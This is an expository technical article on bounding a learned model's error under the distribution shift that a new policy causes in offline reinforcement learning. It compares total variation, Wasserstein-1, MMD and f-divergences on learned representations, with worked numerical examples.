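# Bounding a policy's distribution shift with integral probability metrics on learned representations

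## How a policy changes the distribution its model was trained on

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time, a common cause is a change of policy. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, in each state. Because actions affect which states follow, a new policy leads to states that were rare or absent under the old one, and a model trained on the old policy's data may be badly wrong there. One family of methods measures this shift on the model's internal features with an integral probability metric, a type of distance between probability distributions, and uses the measurement to bound the model's error.

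### Policies, returns and logged data

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, an agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and the action. For a robot at a table, the state might be the positions of its arm and of the objects, and the action might be a motor command. The reward might be 1 when a cup lands in the rack and 0 otherwise.

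A policy's value is its expected return. The return is the sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the interaction would then last ten steps on average.

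Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which would be dangerous with patients and is slow and expensive with robots. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative of learning from a fixed set of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In its medical example, the records are real patients' treatment histories and the actions are the physicians' decisions. Such records are the logged data, and the policy that chose the actions is the logging policy ("behavior policy" in much of the literature). The logging policy may be an unwritten mixture of many people's habits.

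Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. Offline policy improvement means searching for a policy with a higher return using only data already collected. A common approach to both is to fit a model that predicts the reward and the next state, run the new policy in the model, and add up the predicted rewards.

Robotics researchers already evaluate policies inside learned models at some scale. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned a video generator on robot data to predict camera images from a starting frame and a sequence of robot poses. The team ran eight variants of one robot policy inside the video model, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the outcomes with trials on real robots. The model's predictions ranked the variants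 accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Learned models can also be used to improve policies. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent practised only inside a learned model of the game.

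Successes like these don't show how far to trust the model on the next policy. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) complain that existing offline methods cannot reliably estimate from the logged data alone how a policy will perform when it first runs, and that researchers quietly tune those methods with live trials.

### The occupancy distribution

A new policy's data would differ from the log in two ways. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Raghu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates both with a clinician who amputates a limb. The log never shows what would have happened to that patient without the amputation. The patient's later states would also differ, because health takes a different course after an amputation than without one.

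The difference in later states can build up. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about imitation. If a learner is given the best action for every state in the log and errs at rate $\epsilon$ on states of that kind, the best possible bound on its number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because a single mistake can carry it into states unlike any in the log, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. If the learner can also get the best action for the states it visits itself, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$.

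The occupancy distribution captures both the actions and the later states. It is the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \dots\right].$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. A visit at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes $d^\pi$ sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes $d^\pi$ as a discounted frequency of visits. Murphy interprets the discount as a chance of stopping. If we run the policy many times, stop each run with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, and pool all the pairs, then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the fraction of the pool that equals $(s,a)$.

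*Representation Balancing Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2021) notes that the average reward under $d^\pi$ equals the policy's expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. It also restates a classical bound on the error in a return estimated with a model. When multiplied by $1-\gamma$, this error is at most the average, over the new policy's occupancy distribution, of a suitable measure of the model's error at each state-action pair.

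So the average error that matters is the one under the new policy, but the log contains samples from a different distribution. Let $q$ be the new policy's occupancy distribution and $p$ the distribution of state-action pairs in the log. When the log pools many runs, $p$ can be the time-averaged distribution over the recorded steps, as in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training reduces the average error under $p$ but does not directly reduce it under $q$.

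### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and every run starts in A. One action, "go", leads to B; the other leaves the agent in A. B is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the logged runs end with probability 0.1 after each step, so that $p$ is the logging policy's own occupancy distribution.

The logging policy chooses "go" with probability 0.01 per step. It is still in A at step $t$ with probability $0.99^t$, so A's share of the log is

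$$(1-0.9)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\times 0.99^t = \frac{0.1}{1-0.891}\approx 0.917,$$

which leaves about 0.083 for B. The new policy always chooses "go". It is in A at step 0 and never again, so A's share falls to 0.1 and B's rises to 0.9.

Suppose a model fitted to the log has an error of 0.01 in A, where nearly all the data lie, and 0.5 in B.

| | State A | State B | Model's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
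| Error of the model | 0.01 | 0.5 | |
| Share of time, logging policy | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| Share of time, new policy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

A developer who tests this model on held-out logged data finds an error of 0.05. Under the new policy, the same model in the same environment has an error nine times as large. A bigger test set would not reveal the problem, because it would also come from $p$. A less drastic change of policy also increases the error. If the new policy chooses "go" with probability 0.1 per step, it spends 47% of its time in B and the average error is 0.24.

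Errors like these can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the true reward is 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, and the model predicts 0.61 and 0.7 but gets the transitions between states right. The logging policy actually earns 0.57 per step on average and the new policy 0.24. The model predicts 0.62 and 0.69, so it ranks the worse policy higher. A search for the best policy inside this model would favour B because the model overstates the reward there. Levine and colleagues note more generally that maximising the expected return is itself a source of distribution shift.

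Importance sampling weights each logged run by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, and under mild assumptions the resulting estimate is unbiased. But in this example only one logged run in a hundred starts with "go", so that run gets a weight of 100 and the other 99 get zero. Liu and colleagues note that such estimators tend to have high variance, particularly over long horizons and for deterministic policies.

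Real models have this problem too. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) studies world models, here video generators that predict what a robot's cameras will see given its actions. They can produce plausible arm movements and still get wrong whether the gripper touches the object. On a Franka robot arm, policies' success rates in one such model had a correlation of 0.47 with their real success rates. Adding a training objective that targets the effects of small changes in action raised the correlation to 0.79. Insensitivity to actions is only part of the problem. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), a video model's accuracy under the distribution that a policy induces limits how well the model can be used to evaluate that policy. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank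 one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The Gemini result therefore calls for some caution, since the eight policies were all variants of one design.

### Comparing features instead of inputs

With only two states, we can compare $p$ and $q$ by looking at the share of each state. This method fails for camera images because sensor noise alone makes it very unlikely that two sets of photographs of the same table will have any image in common. The sets would therefore look completely different in a pixel-for-pixel comparison, even if the same policy had produced both. Many of the differences that do reflect the policy, such as where the arm casts its shadow, may be irrelevant to the prediction.

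A neural network computes its output in layers, each a function of the layer before. Any hidden layer divides the network into two parts. The lower part maps an input $x$, such as a state-action pair, to a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its feature vector, and the upper part turns that vector into a prediction. The map $\phi$ is the representation, in the sense Lee and colleagues use the term. In Dreamer 4, a separate network compresses the video frames into representations, and the model of the game predicts those instead of pixels.

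Draw inputs from $p$, apply $\phi$ to each, and the resulting vectors follow the feature distribution $p_\phi$. Inputs from $q$ give $q_\phi$ in the same way. These are usually easier to compare than the raw distributions, since a feature vector can be much shorter than an image. They are also closer to what matters, because the upper layers receive nothing else: if two inputs have the same features, the model makes the same prediction for both. (The correct answers may still differ, and that will cause difficulties.)

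Another advantage of a learned $\phi$ is that training can shape it. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both add a distance between feature distributions to the training loss, to find a "balanced" representation in which the two policies' data look alike. Liu and colleagues took the idea from causal inference, where researchers estimate a treatment's effect by comparing people who received it with people who did not, and the two groups often differ before treatment.

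### The claim, and what it depends on

The central claim is that the model's average error under the new policy is at most its average error on the logged data plus a constant times the distance between the two feature distributions. Lee and colleagues prove this for the discounted setting.

In the two-state example, the features can be the states themselves. The distance is then the total variation between the two distributions over states, which is the amount of probability that moves from A to B, 0.817. The constant is the difference in the model's error between B and A, 0.49. Their product is 0.40, and adding the error of 0.05 on the data gives 0.45, so the limit is exact here. But calculating the constant requires the model's error in B, which the developer with the log does not know.

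The choice of distance is therefore one of three things that need checking before anyone relies on the claim, since it affects both how well the shift can be detected from samples and what the constant has to account for.

The claim also depends on whether the representation keeps enough information. A representation that sends A and B to the same vector makes $p_\phi$ and $q_\phi$ identical, so the distance between them is zero. The claim would then imply an error of at most 0.05 under the new policy, but the actual error is 0.45. Liu et al. and Lee et al. rule this case out by assuming that $\phi$ is invertible, so that the features determine the input. An ordinary hidden layer may not be invertible.

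Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the constant cannot be estimated, and in their algorithm they replace the constant with an adjustable weight. With this weight, the sum still works as a training objective, but it is no longer a proven limit on the error.

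## Integral probability metrics and how they relate to total variation

In the two-state example, total variation was the amount of probability that moved from A to B. More generally, an event is any set of inputs, such as "the gripper is within 5 cm of the cup", and total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\sup_{A}\,|p(A)-q(A)|.$$

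The symbol "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no event attains it. Total variation is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

As a second example, let each input be a single real number. The data distribution $p$ is $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the policy distribution $q$ is $N(1,1)$, the same curve moved one unit to the right. The curve for $q$ is higher than the curve for $p$ exactly when $x > 1/2$, so that event has the largest difference in probability. Its probability is 0.3085 under $p$ and 0.6915 under $q$, so the total variation is 0.383.

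Total variation is also the area under one density curve but above the other, which equals 1 minus the area that the curves share (Madras and Sezer, 2010, *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*). Here the shared area is 0.617, so the total variation is 0.383.

### Why total variation would suffice

Let $f(x)$ be the model's error at input $x$, and suppose that it always lies between 0 and $M$. Then

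$$\left|\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]\right|\le M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

To see why, we can split the inputs by which density is higher. Where $q$ is higher, switching from $p$ to $q$ adds a total probability of $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, which raises the average error by at most $M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. Where $p$ is higher, the switch removes the same total probability and lowers the average error by at most the same amount. Since $f$ is never negative, these two effects have opposite signs, so the net change is at most $M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ in either direction.

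In the Gaussian example, an error that equals 1 above 1/2 and 0 below it reaches this limit exactly. Its average is 0.3085 on the data and 0.6915 under the policy.

Total variation would therefore be enough for the central claim, with $M$ as the constant. $M$ is often known in advance, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. However, the bound may be loose. In the two-state example, $M=1$ gives a bound of 0.87, while the actual error is 0.45.

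We can tighten the bound by replacing $M$ with the span of $f$, its largest value minus its smallest. This works because adding a constant to $f$ changes both averages equally. The constant 0.49 in the two-state example was a span.

Other distances are worth considering because no method can reliably estimate total variation from samples without assumptions about the distributions. Total variation also ignores how similar two inputs are, so the two sets of noisy photographs would be at the maximum distance of 1.

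### Changing the test functions

Instead of comparing the probabilities of events, we can compare the averages of functions. Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, studied distances of the form

$$d_G(p,q)=\sup_{g\in G}\,\left|\mathbb{E}_p[g]-\mathbb{E}_q[g]\right|,$$

where $G$ is a chosen set of functions, the test-function class. He proposed the name "integral probability metric" (IPM) because an expectation is an integral. Earlier authors had called them metrics with a ζ-structure.

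Adding functions to $G$ never decreases the distance. If $G$ is too small, the distance may be zero for distributions that differ. For example, if the only test function is $g(x)=x$, the distance compares only the means, so $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$ are at distance zero even though the second has twice the standard deviation. Müller calls a distance with this defect a semimetric.

An error bound follows from the definition. If the error $f$ belongs to $G$, its average changes by at most $d_G(p,q)$ between $p$ and $q$. If only $f/B$ belongs to $G$, for some $B > 0$, the average changes by at most $B\cdot d_G(p,q)$. So $G$ has to be large enough to contain the scaled error and small enough that we can estimate the distance.

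Total variation (TV) is the IPM whose test functions take values between 0 and 1. Many authors let the test functions range from −1 to 1 instead, which gives $2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. Müller calls this doubled quantity "total variation", as do Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, put a factor of one half in front, so that total variation runs from 0 to 1. Below, TV always follows this second convention.

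This factor of two is easy to lose when combining results from different papers, and the resulting bound can be false. In the Gaussian example, the average of the function that equals 1 above 1/2 and −1 below it rises from −0.383 to 0.383. The change is 0.766, twice the total variation.

### Wasserstein-1 distance

A function $g$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that

$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le L\,|x-y|\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

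The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For example, $3x$ has constant 3 and $\sin x$ has constant 1. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 is not Lipschitz, because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs still differ by 1. When inputs are not single numbers, we replace $|x-y|$ with some chosen distance between $x$ and $y$.

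The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ is the IPM whose test functions are the 1-Lipschitz functions. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, it equals the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn $p$ into $q$, which is why it is also called the earth mover's distance.

In the Gaussian example, the two descriptions together show that $W_1$ is exactly 1. The function $g(x)=x$ is 1-Lipschitz and its average is 0 under $p$ and 1 under $q$, so the distance is at least 1. Moving every point one unit to the right turns $p$ into $q$, so the distance is at most 1.

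### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is defined using a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.01 when three units apart.

We can build other functions by adding up copies of the kernel centred at various points $z_i$ with weights $a_i$:

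$$g(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,z_i),\qquad \|g\|^2=\sum_{i,j}a_i a_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

These sums and their limits make up the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm $\|g\|$ measures the size of a function $g$ in this space, and with a Gaussian kernel it is large for functions that take large values or oscillate rapidly. The test functions for MMD are the functions with norm at most 1, which form the space's unit ball.

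Computing $W_1$ generally means searching for the best test function. For MMD the search has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $q$. The formula compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them. Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out these averages for Gaussian distributions and a Gaussian kernel. In the running example, the average similarity is 0.577 within each distribution and 0.489 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.177 and the MMD is 0.421.

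$W_1$ and MMD are the usual alternatives to total variation in policy evaluation too. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026), for example, derives both from the general definition and compares them.

### Which way the inequalities run

For the two Gaussians, total variation is 0.383, $W_1$ is 1 and MMD is 0.421. The general inequalities bound $W_1$ and MMD from above in terms of total variation. A small $W_1$ or MMD does not always imply a small total variation, so in general neither can replace it in the bound $M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$.

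Both follow from the rule that a function's average changes by at most its span times total variation. Let $D$ be the diameter of the input space, meaning the largest distance between any two inputs. A 1-Lipschitz function on this space has a span of at most $D$, so

$$W_1(p,q)\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

Gibbs and Su prove this by considering how mass moves. The mass that $p$ and $q$ share can stay in place, and the remaining $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ moves a distance of at most $D$.

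For MMD, suppose that $k(x,x)$ never exceeds $K$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every function in the unit ball then stays between $-\sqrt K$ and $\sqrt K$. Its span is at most $2\sqrt K$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)\le 2\sqrt{K}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The Gaussian kernel has $K=1$, so in the running example this inequality bounds MMD by 0.766, and the actual value is 0.421. The inequality for $W_1$ gives no finite bound there, because the real line has infinite diameter. In an example from Madras and Sezer, all the probability starts at 0 and a share $1/n$ of it moves to the point $n$. As $n$ grows, the total variation between the old and new distributions falls towards zero, but $W_1$ stays at 1 because a share $1/n$ moves a distance $n$.

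Rearranging the inequalities gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\ge\frac{W_1(p,q)}{D}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\ge\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)}{2\sqrt K}.$$

$W_1$ and MMD bound total variation from below. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) points out that a large MMD shows that two distributions are far apart in total variation. But a small MMD does not show that they are close, so it cannot provide the upper limit on the shift that an error bound needs.

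Treating a lower bound on total variation as its actual value leads to false guarantees. In the Gaussian example, an MMD of 0.421 implies only that total variation is at least 0.211. If a developer used 0.211 as the total variation for a model whose error is 1 for values above 1/2 and 0 for values below it, they would add it to the error under the old policy, 0.3085, and conclude that the error under the new policy is at most about 0.52, when it is actually 0.69.

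### Why no general reverse inequality exists

No constant $C$ makes $\mathrm{TV}\le C\cdot W_1$ hold in general. Gibbs and Su show this with point masses, distributions that put all their probability on one value. Let $p$ be the point mass at 0 and $q$ the point mass at a small $\varepsilon>0$. All the mass moves a distance of $\varepsilon$, so $W_1=\varepsilon$. But the event $x=0$ has probability 1 under $p$ and 0 under $q$, so the total variation is 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. The inequality therefore fails whenever $\varepsilon<1/C$.

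The same example works for MMD. With the Gaussian kernel, the MMD between the point masses is $\sqrt{2-2\exp(-\varepsilon^2/2)}$, which is very close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

A model's error can be 0 at the input 0 and 1 at the input $\varepsilon$. Its average error is then 0 on the data and 1 under the policy, although the two distributions are only $\varepsilon$ apart in $W_1$.

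Point masses are an extreme case, but smooth distributions can behave in the same way. Madras and Sezer compare the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with one whose density is $1+\sin(2\pi nx)$, a wave with $n$ peaks. The total variation between them is $1/\pi$, or about 0.318, for every $n$. Their $W_1$ is $1/(2\pi n)$, or about 0.0016 for 100 peaks, because mass only has to move from each peak to the neighbouring trough. If a model's errors followed the same wave, its average error would differ between the two distributions by an amount that did not shrink as $n$ grew.

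Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) proved a similar result for MMD in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*. They showed that, for a broad set of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. They construct such pairs by making the distributions differ only in rapid oscillations. Test functions that could detect the oscillations have large norms, so they must be scaled down to fit in the unit ball, which also scales down the difference they measure. Some of these kernels are "characteristic", meaning that MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so even with a characteristic kernel, a small MMD does not guarantee that the distributions are similar.

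$W_1$ and MMD with a fixed kernel also depend on the units of measurement. If we divide every input in the Gaussian example by ten, $W_1$ falls by a factor of ten and MMD falls from 0.421 to 0.098. Total variation stays the same, because each event keeps its probability.

| Pair of distributions | Total variation | $W_1$ | MMD, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ | 0.383 | 1 | 0.421 |
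| The same pair, with inputs divided by ten | 0.383 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| Point masses at 0 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both $W_1$ and MMD exceed total variation in the first row, but the other two rows show that this depends on the scale of the inputs, so neither is always the cautious choice. The problem is more serious with a learned representation, because training can change the scale of the features.

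Reverse inequalities do hold under extra conditions, such as when there are only finitely many inputs. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that they also hold after sufficient smoothing of both distributions. An error bound does not need total variation if the error is Lipschitz, a condition that rules out the jump in the point-mass example.

### KL and chi-squared divergences

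Two other common measures of distribution shift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence, work differently. They depend on the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, the same kind of ratio that importance sampling uses as a weight:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],\qquad \chi^2(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

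Both are f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. Neither is symmetric in $p$ and $q$. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an f-divergence and an IPM.

$W_1$ is useful for distributions that do not overlap because it still measures how far apart they are. For point masses at 0 and $\varepsilon$, $W_1$ equals $\varepsilon$, whereas KL and chi-squared are infinite whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 or 1,000, because density ratios contain no information about the distance between inputs.

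KL also depends on how the difference between two distributions is spread over the outcomes. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with the uniform distribution on ten outcomes. One gives a probability of 0.6 to a single outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and the other gives 0.2 to each of five outcomes. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693.

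Unlike $W_1$ and MMD, KL does bound total variation from above. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

With the doubled convention for total variation, Pinsker's inequality becomes $\mathrm{TV}^2\le 2\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the factor of two needs checking here too. Agrawal and Horel (2020) recover Pinsker's inequality from a general method that finds the smallest f-divergence possible for a given IPM value. For chi-squared, the corresponding inequality without the doubling is $\mathrm{TV}\le\frac12\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

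An error bound that uses total variation therefore remains valid if we replace total variation with an upper limit computed from either the KL or the chi-squared divergence. For the two Gaussians, KL is 0.5 and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.5, not far above the true total variation of 0.383. Chi-squared is 1.72 and gives a limit of 0.66.

These limits become weak when the policy often visits inputs that are rare in the log. In the two-state example, where B's share rises from 0.083 to 0.9, KL is 1.93 and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.98, compared with a total variation of 0.817. The chi-squared limit is 1.49, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. If the logging policy had never chosen "go", B would be missing from the log. Both divergences would be infinite, and total variation would be 0.9.

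## Moving the comparison into representation space by a change of variables

The distances in the previous section were between distributions of inputs. To use distributions of features instead, we need to write the change in the model's average error in terms of features alone. A change of variables does this if the representation is one-to-one. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, worked out the argument for medical treatments, and researchers studying policies later adopted it.

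### The derivation

As before, $f(x)$ is the model's error at input $x$, here averaged over any randomness in the outcome. We assume that $f$ is the same under both policies, meaning that a new policy changes how often each input occurs but not the distribution of outcomes given that input.

Suppose that $\phi$ is one-to-one, so no two inputs have the same feature vector. Then it has an inverse $\psi$ that recovers the input from its features, with $\psi(\phi(x))=x$. For now, suppose also that both maps are differentiable and that a feature vector has as many entries as an input. The change in average error is

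$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\int f(x)\,\bigl[q(x)-p(x)\bigr]\,dx.$$

We now substitute $x=\psi(z)$. Since $\psi$ may stretch some regions and compress others, a small volume $dz$ of features corresponds to a volume $|\det J_\psi(z)|\,dz$ of inputs. Here $J_\psi(z)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $\psi$ at $z$. The integral becomes

$$\int f(\psi(z))\,\bigl[q(\psi(z))-p(\psi(z))\bigr]\,|\det J_\psi(z)|\,dz.$$

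The feature densities contain the same factor. A small region of features has the same probability as the region of inputs it comes from, so

$$p_\phi(z)=p(\psi(z))\,|\det J_\psi(z)|,\qquad q_\phi(z)=q(\psi(z))\,|\det J_\psi(z)|.$$

The feature densities therefore absorb the Jacobian, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\int f(\psi(z))\,\bigl[q_\phi(z)-p_\phi(z)\bigr]\,dz.$$

Everything on the right is now a function of the features. Suppose there is a number $B_\phi>0$, the scale constant, such that $g(z)=f(\psi(z))/B_\phi$ belongs to the test-function class $G$. The integral is then $B_\phi$ times the difference in the average of $g$, so the general IPM bound from the previous section gives

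$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]\le\mathbb{E}_p[f]+B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi).$$

Every step before the last is an equality, so the bound is loose only because the last step replaces $g$ with the worst function in $G$. We need this step because we don't know $g$ where the log has no data. Shalit and colleagues note that the tightest choice of $G$ would contain only the loss functions, but calculating that distance would require the missing outcomes. A larger class gives a looser bound that we can estimate from inputs alone, apart from the constant.

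In the Gaussian example, suppose the correct answer at $x$ is $x$ and the model always predicts 0, so its absolute error is $f(x)=|x|$. The average error is 0.798 under $p=N(0,1)$ and 1.167 under $q=N(1,1)$. Let $\phi(x)=x/10$. The inverse is $\psi(z)=10z$, the Jacobian is 10, and each feature density is ten times as tall as the input density and a tenth as wide. As a function of the features, the error is $10|z|$, so $B_\phi=10$ with 1-Lipschitz test functions. The $W_1$ distance between the feature distributions is 0.1, so the bound on the average error under $q$ is $0.798+10\times0.1=1.798$.

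Without the representation, the constant and the distance are both 1, and the bound is still 1.798. Shrinking the features reduced the distance but increased the constant by the same factor. For a real network, $B_\phi$ depends on how steeply the error changes with the features.

### The same argument without densities

The formula with the determinant doesn't apply to many real models. A state-action pair may include a discrete action, which has no density. A hidden layer may also have more units than the input has entries, and then the Jacobian isn't a square matrix. Murakami, Hattori and Kubota (2025), in *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning*, give a proof that avoids both problems. It starts from the identity

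$$\mathbb{E}_p[g(\phi(x))]=\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}[g].$$

On both sides, we draw an input from $p$, compute its features, and evaluate $g$ on them. The identity therefore holds for any representation, even one with no inverse, such as a map that sends every input to the same vector.

The inverse is needed for a different reason. The model's prediction is already a function of the features, but its error also depends on the correct answer, which depends on the input. If two inputs have the same features and different correct answers, the prediction is the same for both but the error may not be, and then no function of the features gives the error at both inputs. An inverse rules this out, because we can always write $f(x)=f(\psi(\phi(x)))=B_\phi\,g(\phi(x))$. Applying the identity under each distribution then gives

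$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]=B_\phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}[g]\bigr)\le B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi).$$

Murakami and colleagues require only that the inverse be measurable, so that the expectations are well defined. Neither map has to be differentiable.

This version covers the two-state example, where there are no densities. Let $\phi$ map state A to 0 and state B to 3. The new policy moves a probability of 0.817 from 0 to 3, so $W_1$ is $0.817\times3=2.45$. The error rises from 0.01 at 0 to 0.5 at 3, a slope of 0.163, which is the smallest possible $B_\phi$. The product of $W_1$ and $B_\phi$ is 0.40, so the bound is exact, as it was with total variation. Mapping B to 300 instead would multiply the distance by 100 and divide the slope by 100, leaving the product unchanged.

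### One-to-one maps leave total variation unchanged

Total variation does not depend on the scale of the features, or on anything else about a one-to-one representation. To prove this, take any event $A$, a set of inputs, and let $\phi(A)$ be the set of their feature vectors. Since no input outside $A$ shares its features with an input inside, $\phi(x)$ is in $\phi(A)$ exactly when $x$ is in $A$. The two events therefore have the same probability:

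$$p_\phi(\phi(A))=p(A),\qquad q_\phi(\phi(A))=q(A).$$

Every event in feature space also corresponds to an event in input space, namely the set of inputs whose features fall in it. The two suprema in the definition of total variation therefore run over the same differences, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)=\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

In the Gaussian example, $\phi(x)=x/10$ moves the point where the two densities cross from 0.5 to 0.05, which is still half a standard deviation from each mean. Each distribution therefore has the same probability above that point as before, so the total variation is still 0.383, although the map shrinks both $W_1$ and MMD.

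When densities exist, the change of variables multiplies both by the same Jacobian factor, so the density ratio at $\phi(x)$ equals the ratio at $x$. KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence are therefore unchanged too. For the rescaled Gaussians, KL is still $0.1^2/(2\times0.1^2)=0.5$.

Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, use the same cancellation for a whole family of measures, one of which is twice the total variation. They study the dependence between a training set and the parameters of the model fitted to it, and they want a measure that stays the same when the parameters' units change. But this invariance is a restriction for a representation trained to make two policies' data look alike, because training cannot lower the total variation between the feature distributions as long as $\phi$ is one-to-one.

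The choice of representation can tighten a bound that uses $W_1$ or MMD, because both depend on which inputs the representation places close together. Suppose the input has two entries, the gripper's distance from a cup in centimetres and the brightness of the image. The new policy holds the arm under a lamp, which lowers the brightness by 100 units and changes nothing else. The model's error depends only on the gripper's distance, changing by at most 1 per centimetre, so the average error does not rise. In input space, $W_1$ is 100 and the error's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound on the rise is 100. Now let $\phi$ divide the brightness by 1,000 and leave the distance alone. $W_1$ falls to 0.1, while total variation stays the same. The Lipschitz constant is still 1, so the $W_1$ bound on the rise falls to 0.1.

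The improvement depends on the error being insensitive to brightness. If the error changed by 1 per unit of brightness, the constant would be about 1,000 and there would be no improvement. We can't check this sensitivity from the logged data when the new brightness levels never occur in them.

### Origins in treatment-effect estimation

Shalit and colleagues wanted to predict how much a treatment would help a particular patient. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but the records show only one. If doctors tended to treat richer patients, a model fitted to the treated group might predict badly for poorer ones. The policy is the doctors' rule for assigning treatment, and the shift is the difference between treated and untreated patients.

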